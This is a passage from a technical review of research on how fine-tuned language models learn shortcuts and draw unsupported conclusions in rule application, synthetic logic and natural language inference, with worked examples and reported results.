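With both facts, the score is 2 and the model gives the conclusion a probability of 88%. With one fact missing, the score is −2 and the probability is 12%. Now fine-tune it only on supported cases. F and G are always 1, and so is the input that goes with the constant term, so all three numbers receive the same push. By the time the score for supported cases reaches 5, each number has risen by 1:

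score = −5 + 5F + 5G

The model now gives supported cases a probability of 99%, but it gives a case with one fact missing a score of 0, which is a probability of 50%. It has become four times as likely to draw an unsupported conclusion, even though every training example was correct. Training on an unsupported case with G missing and a label of 0 would push the constant and F's weight back down without changing G's weight.

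The calculation shows only that the damage is possible, because a language model has far more capacity to keep these cases apart. It may represent "the employer is not stated" as a separate feature, which training on complete examples would hardly change.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) gives evidence of a similar loss in real pretrained models. It compares Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models fine-tuned to answer questions about the better-known half of a set of facts with models fine-tuned on the lesser-known half. All the training answers were true, but the models trained on the lesser-known half did worse on three test sets, by 7, 6 and 4 percentage points.

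Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model that barely remembers a person can still reduce its loss by guessing an answer typical of the question, such as "actor" for any question about an occupation. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's tendency to ignore the name. They proved that this can happen in a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and that training on well-stored facts counteracts it. Their questions needed only one fact each, so the study doesn't show that models ignore a rule's conditions. But if the models in the Chain-of-Knowledge experiments stored the facts about invented people only weakly, fine-tuning may have taught them to ignore the name and give a common answer, such as the country Vevedgta.

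### A path-finding task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, designed a task in which a model can learn nearly every step of an answer without learning the decision the answer depends on. The task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to output that arm, starting from the centre.

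Say the centre is 29, the target is 2 and the correct arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. To choose 12, the model has to trace the connections back from 2. But it can predict 59 from the connection between 6 and 59 alone, because training always shows it the correct previous node. It can learn to predict all the nodes after 12 the same way. Once it has, only the first node after the centre still trains it to find the arm that leads to the target.

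In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) describes this as a shortcut that absorbs the training supervision. He trained small 8-layer models from scratch, each on up to 100 million graphs with two to five arms of five or seven nodes. In the 40 baseline runs he breaks down by node, no model chose the first node better than chance, which is 50% with two arms and 20% with five. Yet in 39 of those runs, the model predicted the next two nodes perfectly when given the correct previous node.

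Bachmann and Nagarajan also gave their models the first node of a randomly chosen arm. For most graphs, the models followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the target. Each step followed a listed connection, even though the arm itself had been chosen without any support.

Worked answers about rules have a similar structure. After "Dana works for Veltro, which is in Leeds", the words "so Dana lives in Leeds" are easy to predict. Training on them teaches a model to finish applying a rule once it has started. Only the opening words depend on whether the rule applies. The parallel is imperfect because a star graph always contains the facts the model needs, so the task tests whether a model looks for those facts but not what it does when they are missing.

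The shortcut is also only part of the explanation. When Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the previous nodes during training, which makes the single lookup unreliable, all five runs with four arms of five nodes succeeded, compared with none before. But this change alone failed in every run with four or five arms of nine nodes. Small graphs also became learnable when he listed each arm's connections in order from the centre outwards, even though the models still used the shortcut. He concludes that training doesn't need to block the shortcut but has to include smaller versions of the search. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the shortcut more weight. In its experiments, ordinary training stayed at 50% on two-arm stars but began to work on binary trees, where a single lookup doesn't give the next node.

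*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed the later nodes and asked only for the first one, so all the supervision went to that node. A model with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned the task when arms had three nodes beyond the centre but failed when they had four. Searching several steps ahead without writing out the steps is evidently hard to learn from the right answer alone, even without a shortcut.

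Pretraining helped only a little. Bachmann and Nagarajan fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early pretrained model, and its accuracy stayed at chance. In the first-node version, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o could handle arms of up to five nodes, two more than the tiny model managed, but failed at six. When the training answers spelled out the search from the target back to the centre, however, models needed only 20 training updates to learn to handle twenty steps. For rules, the equivalent is to write out the search for each fact in the answer, as in the trial-and-error answers.

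### When a written step stops mattering

Writing the steps out helps only if the model goes on to use them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with a 3-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on two million short calculations. Each had a problem, one written step and an answer, in arithmetic that wraps around at 97:

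2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

A model can get the answer from the written step or directly from the problem. Both routes give zero loss on clean data, so those examples don't distinguish between them. To find out which route a model used, the researchers replaced the first number in the step (here, 18) with a random one and checked whether the model's answer changed.

When trained on clean data, the model nearly always relied on the written step, so training need not produce a shortcut even when one would fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler functions, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the problem takes two. When they made the problem harder relative to the step, it took more errors in the written steps before models began to bypass them.

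Those errors could reverse the preference. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted a number in 1% of the problems and 10% of the written steps but kept the original answers. The model first learned to calculate the answer from the written step and was right about 90% of the time. With more training, it switched to calculating from the problem and was right about 99% of the time. It still wrote the step, but its answer no longer depended on that step.

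Training answers about rules can contain the same kind of noise. Some published Chain-of-Knowledge rules include conditions that don't affect the conclusion, such as the birthplace in the distant-relative rule. If the right answer is the same whatever those conditions contain, a model may learn to ignore them. Fine-tuning on a few irrelevant conditions may not be enough to make it ignore conditions in general, and nobody has tested this with rules.

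Wang and colleagues also looked at shortcuts within the problems, which were calculations of the form (a − b) × c that wrap around at 38. They treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as shortcuts. If c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains. On these problems, changing the step altered the model's predictions less than it did across all problems, and the model reached the right answer more often after writing a wrong step. They take these results as evidence that shortcuts make models skip steps.

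Much of the difference follows from the arithmetic, though. After a random replacement, a model that uses every step perfectly will always keep its answer if c = 0, and will keep it half the time if c = 19. Averaged over the three shortcut values, such a model would keep its answer about 52% of the time, compared with 8% across all problems. Only a larger difference would show that the model had skipped the step, and the study does not subtract these baselines. The experiments with corrupted steps are better evidence, because in them the same model stopped using its steps on the same kind of problem as training went on.

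Wang and colleagues suggest that long fine-tuning may also teach language models to skip steps, but this is a conjecture because their own models had no pretraining and learned only arithmetic. Results varied even among these small models. A 5-layer model switched to skipping steps much faster than the 3-layer one, and runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended up using different methods.

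### Which function wins

The choice of optimiser also affects the outcome. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Muon, three common optimisers. Their network had one hidden layer of 256 units and about 800,000 parameters, and they trained it from scratch on 8,192 examples.

In one task, the right answer was the majority of 17 "votes", each a noisy plus or minus signal. The input also contained a single stronger cue, which agreed with the answer in about 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. These are the accuracies on the test, averaged over three runs:

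| Optimiser | When the cue was right | When the cue was wrong | Overall, after training without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 98.2% | 35.7% | 80.4% |
| Adam | 96.2% | 38.3% | 79.8% |
| Muon | 99.0% | 24.7% | 79.9% |

The last column shows that the network could learn the votes. With the cue present, all three optimisers produced models that usually followed the cue when it conflicted with the votes. The cue is a better guide to the training data, since it is right 90% of the time and the votes are right 80% of the time. The logistic calculation suggests that the examples where the cue was wrong should still have kept pushing the network to learn the votes. These exceptions may have had limited effect because a network with 3,124 inputs, many of them pure noise, can memorise them individually.

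Muon relied on the cue most in this task but least in another, where the answer depended on a pair of signals and the cue matched the answer in about 65% of training examples. When the cue was wrong in that other task, Muon's accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 81.7% for gradient descent with momentum and 72.3% for Adam. Zhang and Liu caution that the tasks differed in several ways, including how reliable the cue was. Each optimiser's reliance on the cue evidently varied between tasks, so switching optimisers is unlikely to prevent shortcuts in general.

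Restricting which weights could change had a bigger effect. In a third task, which had no misleading cue but thousands of irrelevant inputs, the network did no better than chance on the hardest half of the problems with any of the three optimisers. When Zhang and Liu retrained it with the weights on the irrelevant inputs fixed at their random starting values, accuracy on those problems rose from about 50% to between 68% and 71%. Hiding the irrelevant inputs only after ordinary training made no difference, so the benefit came from limiting what the network could adapt to during training.

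Developers make a similar choice when they fine-tune only a small share of a language model's parameters, as they often do. But Zhang and Liu knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had generated the data. Developers don't have this information about a language model's parameters, so to protect the model's tendency to check facts, they would first have to find out which parameters are responsible for it.

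## Logical deduction when premises are missing or rearranged

Synthetic logic problems are the cleanest test of whether a model has learned all of a rule's conditions. The prompt contains every fact and every rule, so a wrong answer can't come from a forgotten fact, as it could in the Chain-of-Knowledge experiments. The statements are arbitrary ("If Alice is kind and tidy, then Alice is calm"), so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program can also delete a fact and recompute the right answer for as many problems as needed.

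Few experiments have removed a supporting fact, which is the only direct test of whether a model applies rules without evidence. Most have moved, repeated or reworded the premises, or taken new problems from a different generator. These changes can still reveal a shortcut.

### One problem before and after a deletion

Take three facts: Alice is kind, Alice is tidy, and Alice is shy. There are also three rules:

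- kind ∧ tidy → calm
- calm → brave
- loud → brave

The question is whether we can prove that Alice is brave. A standard method called forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first round adds that Alice is calm and the second adds that she is brave, so this is a two-step problem.

| Change | New facts derived | Is "brave" provable? |
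|---|---|---|
| None | calm, brave | Yes |
| Delete "tidy" | none | No |
| Delete "shy" | calm, brave | Yes |
| Replace "tidy" with "loud" | brave | Yes |
| Replace "tidy" with "tall" | none | No |

Deleting "tidy" leaves the conclusion unsupported, but a model that has learned to go straight from "kind" to "calm" will still answer "yes". The other changes are controls. Without the "shy" row, a model could do well by answering "no" whenever a problem has fewer facts than usual. The "tall" row breaks the proof without changing the number of facts.

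Most tests of this kind are closed-world, so the model never has to abstain, and drawing an unsupported conclusion means answering "yes" to an unprovable problem. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish this error from answering "no" to a provable one.

### SimpleLogic and the number of rules

The best-known study of this kind, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022, not the Chain-of-Knowledge group), tested BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. Its problems, called SimpleLogic, look like the one about Alice but are larger. Each has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, one to three conditions per rule, and a depth of up to six steps.

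They first showed that BERT could solve these problems in principle. They set its parameters by hand so that one layer read the problem and each later layer did one round of forward chaining. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps. Since the network could represent the right method, any failure by a trained BERT would come from what it had learned.

They then generated training problems in two ways. The rule-first generator picks facts, rules and a question at random, then computes the answer. The label-first generator assigns each statement a truth value, then picks random facts and rules that agree with those values. Either one can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so a model that had learned to reason should do equally well on both.

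| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

A model trained on a mixture of both kinds of problem scored nearly perfectly on each. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the label-first generator slightly, so that problems had more alternative proofs, the model's accuracy on six-step problems was 55.2%.

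In the third row, accuracy drops to 53.0% at two steps but then rises as the problems get deeper, which is odd for a model that reasons badly. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and found the same general pattern. They also noticed that deeper problems in this data are more often unprovable, and that one of their models, trained on label-first problems, had learned this correlation and answered "false" too often. A similar bias may explain the rise in accuracy.

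Zhang and colleagues studied the number of rules most closely as a shortcut. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but can never do the reverse. After "tidy" is deleted, for example, adding the rule "shy → brave" makes "brave" provable again. Problems with many rules are therefore provable more often. In the rule-first data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Label-first data also has this correlation, but provability varies with the number of rules in a different way, so a model that has learned to count rules on one kind of problem will misjudge the other.

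To remove the cue, Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million rule-first problems and kept about a tenth, chosen so that half of the problems with any given number of rules, up to 80, were provable. Each number of rules stayed as common as before. The original model was less accurate on this balanced set than on ordinary rule-first problems (88.3% against 95.5% at six steps), so it had been using the number of rules. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on six-step label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, and from 50.0% to 57.2% in the repeat by Enström and colleagues.

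Balancing therefore helped, but it recovered less than a third of the accuracy the original model lost between rule-first and label-first problems at this depth. Other cues remained, such as the average number of conditions per rule, and removing several at once quickly becomes very resource-intensive.

These comparisons changed the mix of problems but didn't remove facts from any individual problem. Their accuracy figures also don't separate unsupported conclusions from missed ones. A model that answers "yes" whenever it sees many rules will draw unsupported conclusions, but a model with the opposite bias will lose just as much accuracy by rejecting statements that the facts support.

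### Training on proofs

Enström and colleagues wanted to know whether training on proofs would prevent the shortcut. They used BART, a model of about BERT's size that can write text, and trained one version to write a whole proof and another to write only the next step. These are the average accuracies over all depths:

| Training | Rule-first to label-first | Label-first to rule-first |
|---|---|---|
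| Answers only (BERT) | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Whole proofs | 75.2% | 80.6% |
| One step at a time | 99.99% | 99.87% |

However, the single-step model relied on a program that applied each rule the model chose, updated the list of facts, and prompted the model again if the rule's conditions didn't hold. The two versions also learned different kinds of proof, since the whole proofs came from an algorithm that works backwards from the question and the single steps came from forward chaining. The result shows that small steps combined with a checker work very well, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

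In this study, the single-step model chose a rule whose conditions were unmet in between 0% and 0.018% of proofs, depending on the training and test data. That is at most about 5 proofs in a test set of 28,000. More often, in up to 0.87% of proofs (about 240), the model wrote a rule that wasn't in the problem, most often because it had copied a real rule and left out one or more of its conditions. Rule overfitting would produce omissions like these, but so would inaccurate copying. Another of the invented rules had "courageous" in place of "fearless".

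These rates are reassuring, but they come from problems in which no facts had been deleted to induce errors. At most points in a proof, at least one usable rule was available. Some of the inapplicable choices arose because the prompt listed the facts right after the rules, and the model treated the conclusion of the last rule as one of the facts.

### Repeated, moved and reworded premises

Layout also mattered for much larger models. *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 problems that need at most three steps. Each premise is a single statement or a pair joined by "or", such as "Alice is not kind or Alice is calm", which means the same as "if Alice is kind, then Alice is calm". The model has to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning.

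The researchers argue that when problems are this small, a test can't contain anything structurally different from the training data. They tested the models on new problems from their own generator and on versions of the two SimpleLogic sets simplified so that each rule had only one condition. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on three-step problems.

| Model | Own generator | Rule-first | Label-first |
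|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.4% | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.4% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

Most of the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on the SimpleLogic sets, but the two in the top rows did not, although Ariyani and colleagues write that all of them did. Each figure is based on about 250 questions, so differences of a point or so aren't meaningful.

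The researchers then gave altered problems to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that had transferred well. In one experiment, they added copies of up to ten premises to the end of the list. Repeating a premise doesn't change the logic, but accuracy on the SimpleLogic sets clearly dropped. In another, they moved the plain facts, such as "Alice is calm". Accuracy fell most when all the facts came first, by up to 14 percentage points on rule-first problems. In the training data, the facts had been scattered among the other premises.

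New training data partly corrected both weaknesses. Training on problems with up to ten duplicates helped the model handle them, although duplicates still hurt its performance on label-first problems. Varying the position of the facts during training made performance depend less on position. But accuracy on three-step label-first problems fell below its earlier level, so reducing one sensitivity didn't make the model better at reasoning in general.

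These tests repeated and reordered premises but removed none. The right answer stayed the same, so a drop in accuracy shows that the model depended on something irrelevant. It doesn't show that the model drew unsupported conclusions, because some or all of the new errors could be failures to draw supported ones. Half of the test problems were unprovable, and a separate error rate for that half would have been better evidence on this question. Even then, rules with a single condition can't show whether a model accepts "kind" alone where a rule requires "kind and tidy".

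An earlier study, *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on inferences such as "A bird can fly. A raven is a bird. So a raven can fly." It then paraphrased the premises, swapped words for synonyms, or negated the conclusion, and found that the models handled these changes inconsistently. However, swapping in synonyms can accidentally leave the argument missing a premise. If "bird" becomes "fowl" in only one premise, the model needs an extra fact to connect the two.

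Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the models retained what they had known before fine-tuning. They took sentences such as "A bird can live up to 100 years", for which no premise permits replacing "bird" with a word like "raven", and checked whether the models still filled in the original word. They concluded that fine-tuning had made the models forget earlier knowledge. But a model that had overfitted to the rule, and so substituted "raven" for "bird" regardless of the premises, would also fail this check. One could easily separate the two explanations by counting how often the wrong answer was the word that the trained inference would have given.

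### Knights and knaves

A model that fails on altered problems may still have learned something general. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found both memorisation and real improvement in the same models. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In their example, Oliver claims that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. Jacob's claim means that Oliver is a knight whether or not Jacob is lying, so Oliver's claim is true and Jacob is a knave.

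To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues changed each puzzle slightly and checked whether a model that had solved the original could also solve the new version:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that survive the change)

If a model solves 90% of its training puzzles but only 40% of those after they are altered, its score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Weak reasoning can also produce a high score, since a model that often makes mistakes will fail some altered puzzles without having memorised anything. But after solving a puzzle, the models were more likely to fail its altered version if they had trained on the puzzle than if it was new. Weak reasoning alone wouldn't explain this difference.

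The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of islanders. The memorisation score reached about 50% on eight-person training puzzles. Replacing part of a claim hurt performance more than renaming people or reordering the claims.

Yet the same training improved performance on new puzzles of other sizes. Llama-3-8B, trained only on the answers to three-person puzzles, gained 41 percentage points on four-person puzzles and 13 on eight-person ones after 50 passes over the training data. Xie and colleagues report in the 2024 version of the study that training GPT-4o-mini on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles raised its accuracy on new ones from almost zero to 52%.

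Memorisation and generalisation can rise together because the memorisation score multiplies accuracy by the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model fails after they are altered. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20% of its training puzzles and still solves 10% of those after alteration. Its score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it later solves 90% and still solves 40% of those after alteration, its score triples to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, although its correct answers have become much more robust. In Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues found that the share of correct answers that failed after alteration fell during training while the memorisation score rose.

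Xie and colleagues came close to testing a rule against the evidence when they changed the definitions so that, for example, knights always lie. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero. The models evidently kept using the familiar rule about knights even though the prompt stated the opposite. The researchers suggest that models have a built-in association between knights and honesty. If so, pretraining may be more responsible than fine-tuning. Testing the same alteration before and after fine-tuning, on puzzles the model could already solve, would help separate their effects.

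The other alterations replaced, reordered or renamed parts of a puzzle, and none removed a claim. But the study's illustration contains an unsupported case, apparently by accident. In the altered version, Jacob claims that Oliver is a knave if and only if Jacob is a knight. This implies that Oliver is a knave. Oliver's own claim is then false whether Jacob is a knight or a knave, so the puzzle doesn't determine which Jacob is. The right response is to abstain about Jacob, but the study's scoring requires a model to identify every islander, so it can't reward abstaining.

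### Removing premises during training

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, removed premises from the training problems instead of the test problems. They trained small transformers from scratch on rule-first problems and paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer. To make a provable problem unprovable, a program deletes facts or rules until the proof fails. After most deletions, it adds a substitute, such as a rule with the same conclusion but conditions that don't hold. The "tall" version of the Alice problem follows the same idea. Morishita and colleagues also include incomplete problems in FLD×2, their training corpus for large language models.

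Adding the partners removed much of the information that the cues gave about the answer. It reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 in the original rule-first problems to 0.02. Some cues remained informative, but less so. For example, the correlation between the answer and how often the queried statement appeared as the conclusion of a rule fell from 0.49 to 0.13.

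Vompa and Tammet compared models trained on equal numbers of problems, with and without partners. When the models answered immediately, training with partners raised accuracy on label-first problems of up to six steps from 76.9% to 85.1%. This gain could be due to chance, because it varied widely between the three runs (a standard deviation of 6.4 points). On problems of seven to twelve steps, which were deeper than any in training, the gain was 7.4 points and varied much less between runs.

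They also sorted the errors in written-out proofs into unsupported steps and missed ones, which accuracy doesn't distinguish. Without the partners, unsupported steps were more common than missed ones. Adding the partners reduced the number of unsupported steps, and the two kinds of error became about equally common. Of the experiments on synthetic logic described here, this is the most direct evidence that training on incomplete problems makes a model less likely to draw unsupported conclusions. The models had only a few million parameters and no pretraining, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a fine-tuned language model.

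All the figures above come from models that learned both to write proofs and to answer immediately. Among models that learned only to answer immediately, adding partners lowered accuracy on new rule-first problems by 27.5 points on average. Vompa and Tammet suggest that these models had depended on the cues and had nothing they could learn from without them.

### More layers and written-out steps

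The hand-built BERT needed only one layer for each step, but trained networks need many more. In the experiments by Vompa and Tammet, all with partners and joint training on proofs, accuracy on label-first problems improved with the number of layers:

| Layers | Up to 6 steps, immediate answer | Up to 6 steps, written proof | 7–12 steps, immediate answer | 7–12 steps, written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
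| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 48 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

On problems no deeper than those seen in training, a network with enough layers didn't need to write out a proof. On deeper problems, writing out the proof still worked better at every network size. Making the network wider helped less than adding layers, but adding layers didn't help without joint training on proofs. When Vompa and Tammet left the proofs out of training, immediate answers were right 65.6% of the time with 8 layers and 61.6% with 32.

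Accuracy also depended on how many conditions each rule had. On five-step rule-first problems, a 4-layer network scored 92% when every rule had one condition but 65% when every rule had three. Vompa and Tammet think that shallow networks combine rules instead of applying them one by one. From A → B and B → C, a network can form A → C and skip a step. Combining rules that have several conditions produces rules with even more conditions, so the method soon becomes impractical. Tests with one-condition rules, such as those by Ariyani and colleagues, may therefore overestimate how well models check conditions.

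Large pretrained models show a similar gap between answering immediately and writing out their steps first. Vompa and Tammet tested open models of about 30 billion parameters without fine-tuning them, and told them to apply a rule only if all of its premises were known. On label-first problems of two or more steps, the models' immediate answers were no better than chance. Qwen3-30B was right more than 90% of the time when it wrote out its steps. In the study by Ariyani and colleagues, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored at least 98% on every set and at every depth. Shortcuts found in models that must answer immediately may therefore be weak evidence of how models behave when they can reason first.

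Rewarding good steps did little to improve the small networks. Vompa and Tammet trained their best models further with reinforcement learning. In some runs, they added 0.1 to the reward for each correct new fact in a proof and subtracted 0.1 for each unsupported one. With GRPO, a standard method, accuracy and the balance between unsupported and missed steps stayed about the same. A second method, FlowRL, made the models worse on deeper problems, mainly because they missed more of the conclusions the facts supported.

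## Language inference and multi-hop questions without the needed text

The statements in logic puzzles are arbitrary, so a model can only get its answers from the prompt. When a question is in ordinary language, the model may also get the answer from hints in the wording or know it from pretraining. Researchers working on language inference and multi-hop questions have tried to measure how often models rely on either, usually by deleting or replacing text that the answer should depend on.

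### The hypothesis-only test

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "A dog runs in a field" entails "An animal is outside". The hypothesis-only test removes the premises from both the training and test data. A model that sees only "An animal is outside" has nothing to compare it with, so it should do no better than guessing.

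On SNLI, a widely used dataset of 570,000 such pairs, it does much better. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model from 2020, once on full pairs and once on hypotheses alone:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 89.4% |
| Hypothesis only | 61.6% |
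| None (always guessing the same label) | 33.3% |

The way people wrote the hypotheses explains this. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote a sentence to fit each label. An easy way to contradict a caption about a boy in a pool is to write "Nobody is in a pool". In the training data, the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "A human" appears in an entailment 93% of the time, because workers often made a true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one. "A tall" appears in a neutral hypothesis 90% of the time, probably because captions seldom mention height.

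The hypothesis-only score of 61.6% shows that SNLI's hypotheses contain a lot of information about the labels. Román Jaimes also concludes that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects these cues rather than inference. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the hypothesis-only model is a different model from the one trained on full pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the two models to people learning the task. Someone who sees only the hypotheses has to use the cues, but someone who also sees the premises may learn to do the task properly. A high hypothesis-only score is therefore a reason to test whether the full model relies on the cues, but it doesn't show that the model does.

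### Changing the premise

Elazar and colleagues test whether a model trained on full pairs uses the premise by replacing it at test time with a premise from another pair. If "The other men shuffled" becomes "The dog barked", the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" no longer follows, and a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They checked 50 swapped pairs by hand from each of three language inference datasets, and the original answer was wrong in all of them. They chose not to delete the premise because the model was never trained on hypotheses alone. If its answer stayed the same, it might not have been using the premise before, or it might just behave oddly on unfamiliar input.

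Across ten datasets and four kinds of task, Elazar and colleagues found that whether models ignored part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. They also tested GPT-3, which learned the task from examples in its prompt. Adding more examples raised its accuracy but made it less sensitive to the swaps, so a model's accuracy can improve even as it relies more on cues.

A random premise is an easy test, though, because a model can reject "The dog barked" as unrelated to men shuffling without checking whether any particular fact holds. The unsupported cases that matter for rule overfitting resemble those where the rule is normally used, so the new premise should stay close to the original. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote such premises by hand for 300 SNLI pairs. They chose pairs whose labels a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had already predicted correctly, since these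 were likely to contain cues. They then tested RoBERTa, another early language model, which they had fine-tuned on full pairs.

RoBERTa gave the correct new label for 76% of the 100 pairs in which the hypothesis no longer followed after the edit, so it drew an unsupported conclusion in at most 24% of them. It did worst on neutral hypotheses that the edited premise now supported, recognising only 42% of 50 cases. In the rest it missed a supported conclusion, which is the opposite of the error that rule overfitting would produce.

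Román Jaimes had a language model make similar edits for hypotheses that contained the strongest cues. ELECTRA-Small got 81.6% of the pairs right, but got both the original and its edited version right in only 63.5% of cases. He reads this gap as a sign that the model was often right for the wrong reasons, but most of the gap would appear even if the errors were random, since a model with a random 18.4% error rate would get both versions right only about 67% of the time. Stronger evidence is that ELECTRA-Small almost never got both versions wrong. A model that gives the cue's usual label to both versions would produce this pattern, because the label fits only one of them. Further fine-tuning on edited pairs raised the share of cases with both versions right from 63.5% to 81.0%, with or without his "dynamic balanced sampling".

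Román Jaimes notes that SNLI labels usually treat the premise, a caption, as a complete description of the scene, so a person it doesn't mention is assumed to be absent. Deleting a detail from the premise can therefore change the label from entailment to contradiction, whereas under an open-world reading, the hypothesis would be unknown.

Another approach is to remove the cue and keep the evidence. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) identified ten cues in MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, and had a language model edit each one out while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis. They counted a cue as used if removing it clearly lowered the probability that a fine-tuned model gave to the associated label. BERT used nine cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although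 this pairing raised the odds of contradiction about tenfold. Some edits removed several cues at once, so the effect of any single cue may be smaller than measured. But the results confirm that a strong correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model relies on it.

### Attestation bias

Attestation bias is a model's tendency to judge that a hypothesis follows from a premise because the model already classes the hypothesis as true. For example, a model may judge that "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush lives in Texas" because the first statement is true, even though the second doesn't support it. *Sources of Hallucination* found this effect by giving models random premises. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could reduce it.

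They trained models on inferences that are valid but have false premises. An entailment graph is a collection of rules about which relations imply which others, and a program built one from news articles without human labels:

1. Extract relations from sentences, along with the type of each participant, such as "person was assassinated in location".
2. Compare which names occur with each relation, and use the overlap to find rules, such as that a person assassinated in a location died in that location.
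3. Fill in random names of the right types. The premise becomes "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the hypothesis "Steve Jobs died in London".
4. Create negative examples by substituting a relation that breaks the inference while keeping the types.

Knowing about Steve Jobs doesn't help with such an example, because the right answer depends only on how the two relations are connected. The training set had 5,500 valid inferences and 5,500 with unsupported conclusions, which were labeled invalid.

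To measure the bias, Cheng and colleagues used Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements about named people and things. They replaced the relation in each premise with a random one but kept the names and the hypothesis, as in the Bush example. The right answer was then nearly always "no", although an earlier manual check of such data had found that 9.6% of the inferences still held. They separately asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and called it attested if the model answered "true". The score is a difference between two probabilities:

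attestation bias = P(accepts hypothesis | attested) − P(accepts hypothesis | not attested)

If a model accepts 60% of attested hypotheses and 40% of the others, its score is 20 percentage points. The table compares the original models with the same models when prompted to reason step by step and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | Step-by-step prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
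| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Llama-3-70B, the largest model, needed more training data for its score to fall as far as Llama-3-8B's. With 2,000 examples, Llama-3-8B's score fell to 14.0 and Llama-3-70B's to 18.6. With 18,000 examples, both scores were below 6.

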